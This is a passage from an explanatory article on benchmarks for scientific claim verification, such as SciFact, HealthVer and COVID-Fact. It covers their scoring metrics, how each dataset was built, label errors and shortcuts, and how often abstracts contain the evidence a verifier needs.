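# Scientific claim verification benchmarks built on abstracts, and what they leave untested

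## What a claim verifier does and how it is scored

A scientific claim verifier is a program that reads a claim and a scientific document and judges whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. Researchers build such programs because the literature grows faster than anyone can read it, and because errors spread through citation. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a case Greenberg traced, in which an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority only because authors kept citing it. Peer reviewers could stop this, but they rarely have time to open the cited papers.

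Researchers compare verifiers by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of claims and documents for which people have already worked out the right answers. The best-known ones, SciFact and HealthVer, take their evidence from the abstracts of papers. COVID-Fact, which usually appears alongside them, takes its evidence from short passages of web pages. A verifier in daily use may have to read whole papers, and how well a good benchmark score predicts its performance on them depends first on what the score measures.

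### Claims, labels and rationales

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact and defined the task. It defines a claim as a single statement about one aspect of a scientific entity or process that a reader can check against one source. "The R0 of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" qualifies (R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects). The view that a government should make people stand six feet apart does not, because it is an opinion. A statement that droplets travel six feet and stay in the air for three hours has to become two claims. Annotators wrote SciFact's claims by rewriting citances, which are sentences that cite another paper, so that each claim made one point and made sense on its own.

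One of the claims is that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies. The abstract paired with it contains the words "feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila produces life span extension". The right label is "supports", though a program can only get there if it has learned that Drosophila is a fruit fly and takes a longer life as a sign of slower aging. Had the flies died sooner, the label would be "contradicts". An abstract about rapamycin in kidney patients would get "not enough information", or NEI, the label for a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. (SciFact's own names are SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOINFO, and HealthVer has NEUTRAL for NEI.)

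The sentence about Drosophila is also the rationale, which is the smallest set of sentences in the document that justifies the label. An abstract can contain several rationales, each sufficient on its own, and one rationale can consist of two or three sentences. A person can use the rationale to check a verdict without rereading the document.

A label describes the relation between one claim and one document. "Supports" would still be the correct label for the fruit-fly study if the study had been badly run or if ten later studies had failed to repeat it. Wadden and colleagues chose this design because, they argue, labeling a claim true or false would require a team of experts to do a systematic review of everything published on it.

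The same claim can therefore carry opposite labels. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) collected evidence on 279 claims from a pool of 500,000 abstracts. Of the 81 claims with evidence from at least two abstracts, 16 were supported by one abstract and contradicted by another. Most of the evidence contradicted the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract, on thyroid cancer alone, supported it.

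The format comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, labeled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked the evidence. SciFact kept the three labels and the marked sentences, and based its main score on FEVER's.

### Checking the literature and checking a citation

People use claim verification for two jobs. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works needs every relevant paper, for and against, so the verifier fails if it misses one, even if all its verdicts are right. A peer reviewer who wants to know whether reference 12 supports the sentence that cites it needs only that paper. Mocan and colleagues define this second job as checking the author's chosen source "regardless of external consensus". A true sentence can therefore fail the check because the author cited the wrong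 paper, and a false sentence can pass because the cited paper supports it.

An NEI verdict also matters more to the reviewer than to the doctor. The doctor moves on to the next abstract, but the reviewer treats the citation as a bad one because it neither supports nor contradicts its sentence. A verifier that answers NEI whenever it is unsure therefore does little harm in a literature search, provided other papers address the same question, but it gives a reviewer many false alarms.

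### Three stages and two settings

In a 2021 competition on SciFact's data, every system with a published description worked in the same three stages (Wadden and Lo, 2021, *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification*).

1. Find the documents. Most systems ranked abstracts by the words they share with the claim, with more weight on rare words, and some then re-sorted the top of the list with a neural network.
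2. Find the sentences. The program scores each sentence of a document for its bearing on the claim, either one sentence at a time or with the whole abstract in view.
3. Judge them. A classifier receives the claim together with the chosen sentences and returns one of the three labels.

A citation checker can skip the search in stage 1 because the author has named the document. It still has to do stage 2, which on a whole paper means picking a few sentences from hundreds, rather than from the perhaps ten in an abstract. Finding the passages of a given paper that bear on a claim is called evidence localization. Newer systems can combine this step with the judging. In the default mode of Mocan and colleagues' tool, a large language model reads the full text of the cited paper and returns both the passages and the verdict in one call.

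Errors at one stage carry into the next, so if stage 2 passes on the wrong sentences, stage 3 can return the wrong label even when its reasoning is sound. Researchers therefore test verifiers in two settings. In the gold-evidence setting, which papers often call "oracle", the verifier receives the gold evidence, meaning the document or sentences that human annotators marked as settling the claim, and only has to judge the claim. In the open setting, it must find the evidence itself.

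Tests differ in how much evidence they give the verifier, and their names don't always make this clear. SciFact's "oracle abstract" test supplies the right abstract but leaves the verifier to pick the sentences, while its "oracle rationale" test supplies the sentences too. Readers need to know which kind of test produced a score.

### Scoring the verdicts

Take ten invented claim-abstract pairs. In four the abstract supports the claim, in three it contradicts it, and in three the right label is NEI. Two verifiers, A and B, return these verdicts:

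| Correct label | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Supports (4 pairs) | 4 supports | 3 supports, 1 NEI |
| Contradicts (3 pairs) | 1 contradicts, 1 supports, 1 NEI | 3 contradicts |
| NEI (3 pairs) | 3 NEI | 2 NEI, 1 supports |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Verifiers A and B each got 8 of 10 right, an accuracy of 0.80, but A missed two of the three contradictions and B missed none.

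Precision and recall, which are calculated for one label at a time, show this. Precision is the share of the verifier's "contradicts" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real contradictions that it caught. A gave that verdict once and was right, so its precision is 1.00, but it caught only one of the three real contradictions, so its recall is 0.33. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For A's contradictions, F1 is 0.50, while an ordinary average would be 0.67. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* explains that a search engine that returns every document has perfect recall, so an ordinary average would give it at least 0.50, whereas F1 stays closer to the lower of the two numbers.

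Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A scores 0.89 on "supports", 0.50 on "contradicts" and 0.86 on NEI, so its macro-F1 is 0.75. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels before computing precision and recall. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that micro-F1 equals accuracy when all three labels are pooled.

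SciFact's micro-F1 ignores correct NEI (not enough information) verdicts. It counts only the claim-abstract pairs that the verifier labelled "supports" or "contradicts" and those whose correct label is one of these two. Verifier A gave six such verdicts, five of them correct, and seven pairs should have received one. Its precision is 5/6, its recall is 5/7, and its micro-F1 is 0.77.

| Score | Verifier A | Verifier B |
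|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Micro-F1 without NEI, as in SciFact | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Recall on contradictions | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Macro-F1 separates the two by six points, which is a small gap when one of them misses two out of three contradictions.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested small open models on 2,035 claims. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both reached 81% accuracy, but Llama caught 39% of the contradictions and Qwen3 caught 80%. Contradictions made up only 7.5% of the set. A program that always answered "not enough information" (NEI) would have had 50.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.22.

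The name "macro-F1" refers to two different formulas. Some papers average precision and recall over the labels first and then combine the two averages. Verifier A scores 0.81 by that formula, the same as Verifier B under the usual one, so a reader who compared the two figures across papers would wrongly conclude that the verifiers are equal. Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5, and that few of the competition reports he surveyed give a formula.

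Accuracy also depends on the mix of labels. If only three of 100 pairs are contradictions and Verifier A behaves as before, its accuracy is 98%, even though it still catches only one contradiction in three. Precision depends on the mix too. A reviewer who sends only suspicious claims might submit 10 pairs whose correct label is "supports", 60 "contradicts" and 30 NEI. A would then return 30 "supports" verdicts, 20 of them wrong. Recall for each label does not depend on the mix, and Opitz recommends reporting it for each label when there are only a few labels. His argument assumes that the texts stay equally hard. Moving from abstracts to whole papers breaks that assumption, so even recall has to be measured again.

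Some verifiers add a fourth verdict, "partially supported", but most benchmarks have no matching label. Lenient scoring counts it as "supports", and strict scoring counts it as NEI. The scoring rule can affect accuracy more than the choice of model does. Mocan and colleagues' tool, for example, has an accuracy of 0.91 on SciFact under lenient scoring and 0.65 under strict scoring.

### Scoring the search for evidence

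Other metrics apply to the ranked list of sentences (or documents) that a verifier produces before it judges the claim. Of the ten pairs, only the seven labelled "supports" or "contradicts" have gold sentences. Suppose Verifier A passes its top three sentences to the judging stage, and the first gold sentence is at rank 1 in three pairs, rank 2 in two, rank 4 in one, and rank 5 in one.

Hit rate is the share of pairs with at least one gold sentence among the top k, where k is the number of sentences passed on. Here k is 3 and the hit rate is 5/7, or 0.71. With k at 5 it would be 1.00, so a hit rate can't be interpreted without its k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all pairs, of 1 divided by the rank of the first gold sentence, so it is higher when gold sentences rank near the top. Here it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5)/7, or 0.64.

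Recall at k is the share of all the gold sentences that appear in the top k. If two of the five successful pairs have a second gold sentence that ranks below third, those pairs each count as half, and the average recall at 3 is 4/7, or 0.57. The names vary here too. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues use "Recall@k" for what Mocan and colleagues call hit rate. Hit rate and recall can differ widely. On whole papers, one of Mocan and colleagues' search methods has a hit rate of 0.69 and a recall at 3 of 0.49.

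A verifier may happen to reach the right verdict with only part of the rationale needed to justify it. SciFact therefore has a stricter version of its abstract score, which gives credit only if the label is right and the verifier's sentences, three at most, include a complete rationale. Under that rule, Verifier A loses credit for the two pairs with a missing second sentence, and its micro-F1 drops from 0.77 to 0.46. SciFact also scores sentences individually, and each superfluous sentence a verifier returns lowers its precision.

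If the two pairs with gold sentences at ranks 4 and 5 are the two contradictions that A missed, its judging stage never received the evidence for them. Given the gold sentences, it may well get both right, which would raise its accuracy from 0.80 to 1.00 with no change to the program. A score computed on gold evidence therefore does not measure retrieval failures like these.

### Agreement between annotators

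All these scores are computed as if the gold labels were correct, but the labels are human judgements, and people disagree. Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance* gives an example in which two judges decide whether 400 documents are relevant. They agree on 370, or 92.5%, but both say "relevant" so often that they would agree on 66.5% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.776. By the rule of thumb given there, a kappa above 0.8 is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a doubtful basis for a test. SciFact's annotators reached 0.75 on their labels, which is in the fair range.

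Applying the same formula to a verifier's labels and the gold labels gives 0.69 for Verifier A and 0.70 for Verifier B, so correcting for chance does not reveal the missed contradictions either.

When researchers scored search engines against one judge's opinions and then another's, the scores shifted considerably but the order of the systems hardly changed. A merely fair kappa may therefore matter less for choosing the better of two verifiers than for estimating how often a single verifier will be wrong.

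## How SciFact, HealthVer and COVID-Fact were made

Building a claim verification benchmark means deciding where to find claims, how to get false ones, what to use as evidence, who should assign the labels and what the labels should mean. SciFact, HealthVer and COVID-Fact differ on nearly all of these choices.

Wadden and colleagues designed SciFact to help researchers make sense of scientific findings. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) introduced HealthVer in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* to check what people read online about COVID-19. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) had a similar aim in *COVID-Fact*, but to save money they automated much of the work that people had done for SciFact.

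| | SciFact | HealthVer | COVID-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,409 | 1,855 | 4,086 |
| Source of claims | Citances in biomedical papers | Search-engine snippets | Titles of Reddit posts |
| Source of false claims | One expert's negations | Claims found online | Automatic word replacement |
| Evidence | 5,183 abstracts | 738 passages from abstracts | Sentences from web pages, including papers and news |
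| Supports / contradicts / NEI | 556 / 337 / 516 claims | 4,986 / 3,227 / 6,117 claim-evidence pairs | 1,296 / 2,790 / none |
| Kappa | 0.75, on labels | 0.76, on labels | 0.5, on evidence sentences |

### Where the claims come from

For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues sampled papers that had been cited at least ten times and were published in well-regarded journals, such as *Nature*, *Cell*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*. They then collected sentences in which other papers cite them. Claim writers saw each citing sentence in its surrounding text and could write up to three claims from it. They did not see the cited paper's abstract, so they could not copy its wording.

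One citance is about the need for more research on a signaling pathway in fat tissue and its link to atherosclerotic CVD. It includes a passing reference to "the major role that IL-6 signaling plays in this condition" (IL-6 is an immune system protein), with citations to references 44 and 45, described there as large Mendelian randomization studies. Such studies use inherited gene variants to separate causes from correlations. The claim writer kept only the point about IL-6, spelled out "CVD" and wrote: "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

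The new sentence makes sense on its own, but it omits some of what the author said about the sources. A peer reviewer might well want to know whether references 44 and 45 really are large Mendelian randomization studies, and the rewritten claim doesn't test whether a verifier can check that. Wadden and colleagues also mostly used citances with a single reference, because these gave specific claims that were easy to verify, but a citation checker has to handle the harder sentences too.

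To collect claims for HealthVer, Sarrouti and colleagues searched Bing with 80 questions about COVID-19, such as whether garlic protects against it or 5G technology causes it. They read the text snippets from the top 40 results and extracted claims by hand. Most of the claims came from news articles, blogs and social media.

Two HealthVer claims came from a snippet returned for the question about the origin of COVID-19: "Coronavirus may have originated in bats or pangolins" and "The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, China." Another snippet reported that 27 scientists had condemned conspiracy theories about an unnatural origin. The claim taken from it was "COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", which is the theory the scientists were condemning. A HealthVer claim is therefore something people were saying at the time, but not necessarily what the web page asserted.

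COVID-Fact uses post titles from r/COVID19, a Reddit forum whose moderators require every post to link to a source. Saakyan and colleagues began with 22,646 posts and kept the 6,154 whose titles were full statements. They then removed posts with too few upvotes, posts that linked to little-visited sites, and posts whose source was missing from Google's top five results for the title. After a manual check, 1,407 claims remained. Another 111 were removed because crowd workers could not agree on any evidence for them, which left 1,296. One of these is "Closed environments facilitate secondary transmission of coronavirus disease 2019."

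Only those 1,296 claims come from Reddit. Software produced the other 2,790, although the paper describes all 4,086 as "real-world claims". Such descriptions are unreliable across this literature. Wadden and colleagues call SciFact's claims natural because they are based on sentences in real papers, while Sarrouti and colleagues call the same claims synthetic because annotators rewrote them.

### Where the false claims come from

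Authors normally cite papers that agree with them, so citances yield few claims that the cited papers contradict. To get more, Wadden and colleagues had an expert in natural language processing (NLP) write negated versions of existing claims. "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia." (Microerythrocytes are unusually small red blood cells.) Most negations reverse the direction of an effect this way. The expert avoided obvious words such as "not" because a program could learn to recognize false claims from them without reading the evidence. Claims that could not be negated without such words were skipped.

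No one had to write negated claims for HealthVer because many claims people make online already conflict with the research. For example, the abstract of a bioRxiv preprint says that "bats or pangolins might be the original hosts for the virus". Annotators labeled this passage as supporting a claim that the virus came from bats or pangolins, contradicting a claim that its origin was unnatural, and neutral on a claim about Wuhan.

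Saakyan and colleagues automated the negation in three steps:

1. A language model trained on SciFact picks out the words that carry most weight in the claim.
2. Another model, trained on coronavirus papers, proposes replacements for them, which gives 10 to 30 altered claims.
3. A third model scores how strongly each altered claim contradicts the original, from 0 to 1. Up to three claims with scores above 0.9 go into the dataset.

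For the claim about closed environments, this procedure replaced "facilitate" with "prevent", which is a good negation. But when Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) inspected COVID-Fact's negations in *MultiVerS*, a paper about a verifier that reads whole abstracts, they found that only about a third were truly refuted. Most of the rest were ungrammatical or paired with irrelevant evidence. "Regn-cov2", the name of an antibody treatment, had become "On-cov2", which does not exist. A claim that immunity lasts for six months had become a claim that it lasts for six weeks, which follows from the original.

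Saakyan and colleagues had estimated that 76% of the altered claims above their threshold were contradictory. They based this figure on crowd workers' judgments of whether the original claim implied the altered one. An altered claim can fail that test without contradicting the original. For instance, replacing "people in UK" with "mice in UK" produces a claim about a different subject. This probably explains why the two estimates differ so much.

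If the lower estimate holds for the whole dataset, about 1,860 claims, or 46% of COVID-Fact, are wrongly labeled "refuted". This figure is rough because Wadden and colleagues did not say how many negations they inspected, but even at the higher estimate of 76%, some 670 labels would be wrong.

### What a negated claim tests

A good negation has the same subject and nearly the same words as a claim that the abstract supports, so matching words does not help a verifier tell the two apart. The verifier has to work out the direction of the finding, which can take several steps. For example, one SciFact claim is that a protein called MVP makes tumors less aggressive, but the finding in the abstract is that knocking out MVP inhibits tumor progression. The verifier has to infer that knocking out a protein removes it, and that if tumors then progress less, the protein was making them worse.

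Authors can miscite a paper without reversing its finding. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in men over 60. The negated claim would be that the drug raises blood pressure. A careless author might instead write that it lowers blood pressure in adults, or that it prevents strokes. Both claims go beyond what the trial found without reversing it, so the correct label may be NEI (not enough information) rather than "contradicts". Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, collected real errors in citations of highly cited papers.

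A verifier that catches 90% of SciFact's contradictions has thus shown that it detects reversed findings, but it could be much better or much worse at detecting exaggeration. HealthVer's false claims are closer to real mistakes because people made them, but nobody had cited the abstracts to support them. They resemble the errors of someone who hasn't read the paper more than those of someone who read it too quickly.

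### Where the evidence comes from

In SciFact, the evidence for a claim is the abstract of the paper that the citance cites. The claim about IL-6 would be paired with the abstracts of references 44 and 45, one at a time. Wadden and colleagues chose abstracts over whole papers partly because annotators can label more of them.

The collection of 5,183 abstracts also contains distractors, which make the search harder. For each citance, the team added five papers that the same article cites in a different paragraph. These papers tend to cover similar topics, but they are unlikely to contain evidence about the statement because the article's author knew of them and did not cite them for it. In a much larger collection, a verifier might find relevant abstracts that no annotator had read, and the scoring would count them as errors.

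Sarrouti and colleagues searched the July 2020 version of CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus papers. A program ranked the papers by relevance to each of the 80 questions, and annotators received the top ten abstracts. For each claim, they could extract up to four passages from each abstract. A verifier tested on HealthVer in its original form gets one of these passages with the claim, so it does not have to find the abstract or the relevant passage within it.

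HealthVer has only 738 passages for its 14,330 pairs, so each passage appears in about 19 pairs on average. The team kept the claims in the test set out of the training set, but it divided the data by claim rather than by question. A verifier trained on HealthVer can therefore be tested on a passage that was also in its training data, paired with another claim on the same topic, which gives it an advantage it would not have with a new paper.

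COVID-Fact's evidence comes from the page linked in the Reddit post and four more pages from a Google search. Software selected the five sentences most similar to the claim, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the ones that supported it. For the claim about closed environments, the evidence was a sentence from a medRxiv preprint: "It is plausible that closed environments contribute to secondary transmission of COVID-19". COVID-Fact reused the same sentence as evidence against the altered claim, which contains "prevent", without anyone checking the new pair. This works when the altered claim is a true opposite of the original, but fails when the replaced word changes the subject.

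Other evidence comes from the news. The claim "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" has a BBC article as its source, and one of its evidence sentences describes scientists "injecting coronavirus RNA". The Oxford vaccine was not an RNA vaccine, so this sentence must be about a different one. Both the software and the workers apparently accepted it because it contains the right words about immune responses.

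COVID-Fact is therefore only partly a test on abstracts. For their experiments with MultiVerS, Wadden and colleagues kept only the evidence they could match to abstracts in CORD-19. They discarded the rest, including news articles, whose text the public release did not contain. This left 1,216 of the 4,086 claims. A score reported on "COVID-Fact" may come from either the full version with web pages or this smaller version with abstracts, and scores on the two are not comparable.

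### Who assigned the labels

Wadden and colleagues describe SciFact's claims as expert-written. Of the 23 people who wrote them, 15 were undergraduates in the life sciences, four were graduate students, and four were experts in scientific NLP. A similar group of 13 annotators labeled the claim-abstract pairs, and none of them labeled claims they had written. Each annotator had to pass a ten-question quiz, and an NLP expert reviewed their work until it was reliable. A second annotator independently labeled 232 of the pairs, which gave a kappa of 0.75 for the labels. Kappa was 0.71 for which sentences belonged to the rationale.

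Three members of the research team with experience in biomedical NLP annotated HealthVer. They averaged less than a minute per pair, and a second labeling of 603 pairs gave a kappa of 0.76. Sarrouti and colleagues give an example of a pair on which reasonable people can disagree. The claim is that COVID-19 cases drop in warm weather, "But Not Much", and the evidence is that each additional degree reduces growth by 13 to 17 cases a day. Annotators might label this as support, contradiction or neutral, depending on how large a drop they count as "not much".

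Nobody independently labeled the pairs in COVID-Fact. A claim from Reddit is labeled "supported" if it passed the filters and crowd workers found evidence for it, and a claim is labeled "refuted" if software altered it. The kappa of 0.5 measures agreement between two groups of workers on which sentences were evidence, in a sample of 100 claims, so it should be compared with SciFact's 0.71 for rationale sentences, not its 0.75 for labels. The workers had no medical training, and at this level of agreement another group would often have picked different sentences.

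Labels by trained annotators contain errors as well. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), annotators re-examined suspicious items from a group of fact-checking benchmarks that includes SciFact. They judged 117 items to be mislabeled and 159 to be ambiguous, and found that the verifiers were wrong on 68. *DeepFact* (2026) likewise attributes some disagreements between its verifier and SciFact to evidence that does not match the label.

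### What the labels mean

The same label can mean different things in different datasets, and NEI varies the most. In SciFact, it means that an annotator read the cited paper's abstract and found nothing that settled the claim, so there was no rationale to mark. In HealthVer, annotators picked out a passage for neutral pairs too, preferably one that was on topic but left the question open. COVID-Fact has no NEI label.

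SciFact marks no evidence sentences for NEI claims, which can spoil a test. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained several models on SciFact's claims and annotated sentences, without the rest of the abstract. The evidence field was empty in all 243 NEI training examples and in no others, so the models learned that an empty field means NEI. BioLinkBERT identified all 112 NEI claims in the SciFact test, but only one of 727 in HealthVer, where the field is never empty.

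This problem arises from how people use SciFact, although Kumar calls it a flaw in the dataset. SciFact still includes the abstracts that the annotators read for the NEI claims. In their own experiments, Wadden and colleagues replaced the missing evidence with the sentences from the abstract that were most similar to the claim. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues instead dropped the claims without evidence, along with those whose evidence came from several papers. That reduced SciFact's 809 training claims to 448, all of them either supported or contradicted, so a score on this set doesn't measure whether a verifier can recognize NEI. Interpreting a SciFact score therefore requires knowing what the verifier received for the NEI claims.

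Many HealthVer claims make several points at once. A passage counts as supporting such a claim if it supports one point and is neutral on the others, and as contradicting the claim if it contradicts one point. For example, one claim is that ferrets can catch the coronavirus and may pass it on to other ferrets, but that poultry and pigs do not seem to be at risk. The evidence passage states that ferrets and cats are highly susceptible and can transmit the virus. Its label is "supports", even though it does not mention poultry or pigs.

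This rule suits someone collecting evidence on a question, because even half an answer is useful. It is wrong for a peer reviewer, who would want to know if a cited paper supports only half of a sentence. A verifier trained on HealthVer learns to accept such citations, and one that rejects them scores lower on the benchmark. SciFact avoids this problem by limiting each claim to one point, but it therefore doesn't test verifiers on partly supported sentences.

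In COVID-Fact, the "refuted" label covers claims that contradict the evidence, as well as claims that are nonsensical or change the subject. In practice, the label is closer to "the evidence does not support this wording". A verifier can therefore score well by detecting a word that does not fit the evidence, even if it cannot identify contradictions.

### Guessing the label from the claim alone

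If false claims have a recognizable style, a model can score well without using any evidence. Researchers test for this with a claim-only baseline, a model trained to predict the labels from the claims alone. Its score should be close to that of a program that always gives the most common label.

| Accuracy | SciFact | HealthVer | COVID-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | about 41% | 40% | 68% |
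| Model that sees only the claim | 44.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Same model with gold evidence | 75.7% | 80.7% | 83.5% |

On SciFact, a model shown only the claim scored just about three points higher than always guessing the same label, so the expert's negations do not seem to have an obvious style. When Wadden and colleagues showed a model the abstract without the claim, it reached 53.3%. The abstract alone therefore predicts the label better than the claim alone, but still not well.

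On HealthVer, the claim-only model gained ten points. Sarrouti and colleagues correctly conclude that the wording of a claim is not enough to classify it, but the wording does help, probably because the training and test claims answer the same 80 questions. A model trained on several claims about a man-made virus, all labeled as contradicted, can guess the label of the next one.

COVID-Fact's 67.5% is about what a model would score by answering "refuted" every time, because 274 of the 404 test claims are refuted. The model's macro-F1 of 40.0 is also almost exactly what this would give. Saakyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned no spurious link between claims and labels. The evidence is weak, because a model that settles on a single answer may simply have failed to learn. Some of the altered claims contain nonexistent words, such as "On-cov2", and a better model might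 well use them to predict the label.

A claim-only baseline also cannot detect a shortcut in the evidence. SciFact passed this test in 2020, but the empty evidence fields that Kumar's models exploited would not have affected the result. A fuller check would include a model given only the evidence and another given only simple features, such as the length of the evidence.

### Check-COVID and HealthFC

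*Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) later applied SciFact's method to news articles that cite scientific papers. Its 1,504 claims are split almost evenly among "supports", "contradicts" and "not enough information" (NEI). Annotators wrote 1,182 of them and took the other 322 word for word from the articles. The evidence comes from the abstracts of the cited papers.

The annotators also wrote the negations, with instructions to avoid words like "not" and "no". But 32% of the contradicted claims they wrote contain one of those two words, compared with 10% of the supported ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because their models did no better on contradicted claims than on supported ones. A claim-only baseline would have tested this more directly, but they do not report one. They also do not report a kappa, since agreement is hard to measure when annotators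 each write their own claims. Reviewers checked every annotation instead.

Each NEI example pairs a claim with a sentence from its abstract that was not part of the evidence. The sentence is on the right topic, so a verifier cannot identify NEI examples by an empty evidence field. But the evidence is elsewhere in the same abstract, so the label is correct only if the verifier is given just that sentence. A verifier given the whole abstract might correctly answer "supports" and be marked wrong.

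*HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) has 750 claims, in German and English, about everyday health questions such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. The claims come from Medizin Transparent, a website where a team at Cochrane Austria, part of an international organization that reviews medical research, answers questions from the public. The team had already searched the literature and reached a verdict on each claim, so the labels are judgments on the research as a whole, a kind of label deliberately left out of SciFact. The team found 202 claims supported and 125 refuted, and for the remaining 423 the research was missing or too poor to decide.

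The verifier reads the website's own article about that research, not the research itself. The article explains the studies in plain language and averages 59 sentences, which is longer than an abstract, and the verifier has to find the few sentences that matter. In those sentences, however, a medical writer has already interpreted the studies and stated a conclusion for lay readers. Two annotators marked these sentences, and their agreement was a kappa of 0.72. A claim-only model had a macro-F1 of 39.3, compared with 24 for always answering NEI and 81.9 for the same model when given the marked sentences.

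## Whether the abstract contains the evidence

A verifier can read an abstract correctly and still be wrong about the paper if the abstract omits or misreports the relevant finding. How often this happens depends on which claims people check. SciFact and HealthVer had little evidence about how often it happens when they chose to use abstracts.

### Why the benchmarks use abstracts

Wadden and colleagues gave three reasons for checking SciFact's claims against abstracts rather than full documents. Annotators can label more abstracts. SciFact's annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. In earlier projects that used full documents, annotators had often disagreed with one another.

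The evidence of disagreement comes from BioMedSumm, a dataset of 314 citations to 20 papers, on which experts reached only 21.7% agreement. Their task differed from SciFact's. They had to mark the passages in the cited paper that a citance referred to, and nobody had first rewritten the citances as single claims. Two experts can mark different passages and still agree that the paper supports the citance, so the figure measures agreement on where the evidence is rather than on the label.

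Sarrouti and colleagues used abstracts for HealthVer because Wadden and colleagues had found evidence in 63% of SciFact's. But SciFact pairs each claim with a paper that a scientist cited for it, so the paper probably addresses the claim. HealthVer's claims come from the web, and a search program picked the papers, so SciFact's figure is a poor guide to how often HealthVer's abstracts contain evidence.

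Tool builders also rely on abstracts because they are easier to get than full texts. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, describe a citation checker that reads the abstract first and the full text only if necessary. They tried to retrieve 412 papers cited in a dataset derived from SciFact, and got the abstract for 95% of them but the full text for only 81%. Most of the full texts came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, so full texts may well be harder to get in other fields.

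### Whether 63% holds for ordinary citations

SciFact's claims are a selective sample of what authors cite papers for. Wadden and colleagues favored easy citing sentences with a single reference, so 91% of the claims have only one cited abstract. Annotators also skipped citing sentences that made no statement about a specific finding, so a sentence that cites a paper for its staining method would probably not have produced a claim, although a reviewer might want to check it.

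Divoli, Nakov and Hearst (2012), in *Do Peers See More in a Paper Than Its Authors?*, compared abstracts with citances, the sentences in other papers that cite them. They marked concepts such as proteins, functions and experimental methods by hand in six abstracts and 136 citances. A program then did the same for 104 papers and 11,199 citances. Taken together, the citances contained most of the concepts in the abstracts and 20% more, mainly molecules and experimental methods. Citances that cited only one paper contained fewer concepts, but a much larger proportion of those concepts also appeared in the abstract.

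This suggests that favoring single references in SciFact raised its share of abstracts with evidence. But part of the difference arises because a sentence with four references can contain concepts from four papers, and no single abstract would cover them all.

Even citances with one reference contained information missing from the abstract. In 23 of them, Divoli and colleagues found 73 types of concept that the abstracts lacked. After excluding those with no biological meaning, they found all but a few of the rest in the papers' full text or index terms.

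An abstract can share a concept with a claim without settling the claim, so these counts can't be used to correct the 63% figure. They only make it likely that the share is lower for ordinary citations.

### What an NEI label can mean

SciFact's annotators found no evidence in the other 37% of cited abstracts and labeled those pairs NEI (not enough information). Someone who has read only the abstract can't tell whether the body of the paper supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

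When an abstract lacks the evidence to judge a claim, the correct label in SciFact is NEI (not enough information), regardless of what the paper's body contains. A peer reviewer would distinguish between three cases. If the body supports the claim, the citation is fine. If the body contradicts it, the citing author has made a serious mistake. If the paper never addresses the claim, the citing author has probably cited the wrong source.

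A verifier that reads the whole paper can therefore be marked wrong for a correct verdict. This may have happened to the system built by Sadeghi and colleagues, which turned to the full text for 30 of 91 test claims after answering NEI from the abstract. In seven of those cases, by their count, it replaced a correct NEI with a wrong verdict, which they attribute to noise in the retrieved passages. But the labels used for scoring were based on abstracts, so some of the seven papers may settle the claim in their full text. One would have to read them to find out.

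HealthVer's neutral label is even less informative because it applies to only one passage. Another sentence in the same abstract could still provide the answer.

### Claims about amoeba genes

*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what abstracts leave out. It uses dictyBase, a database about *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba in which biologists study how cells move and develop. The database's curators write short notes about each gene and cite papers for them. According to one note, the messenger RNA of the gene *pkaC* rises from a low level to a peak at 20 hours during normal development. The abstract of the cited paper describes the study in general terms and does not mention this pattern.

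The benchmark contains 1,656 such claims about 862 genes. Some claims cite more than one paper, so there are 1,857 claim-article pairs. The language model Llama 3.3 sorted the pairs by how much of the claim the cited abstract supports.

| The cited abstract | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim in detail | 816 | 44% |
| Supports only the core of the claim | 654 | 35% |
| Is insufficient | 387 | 21% |

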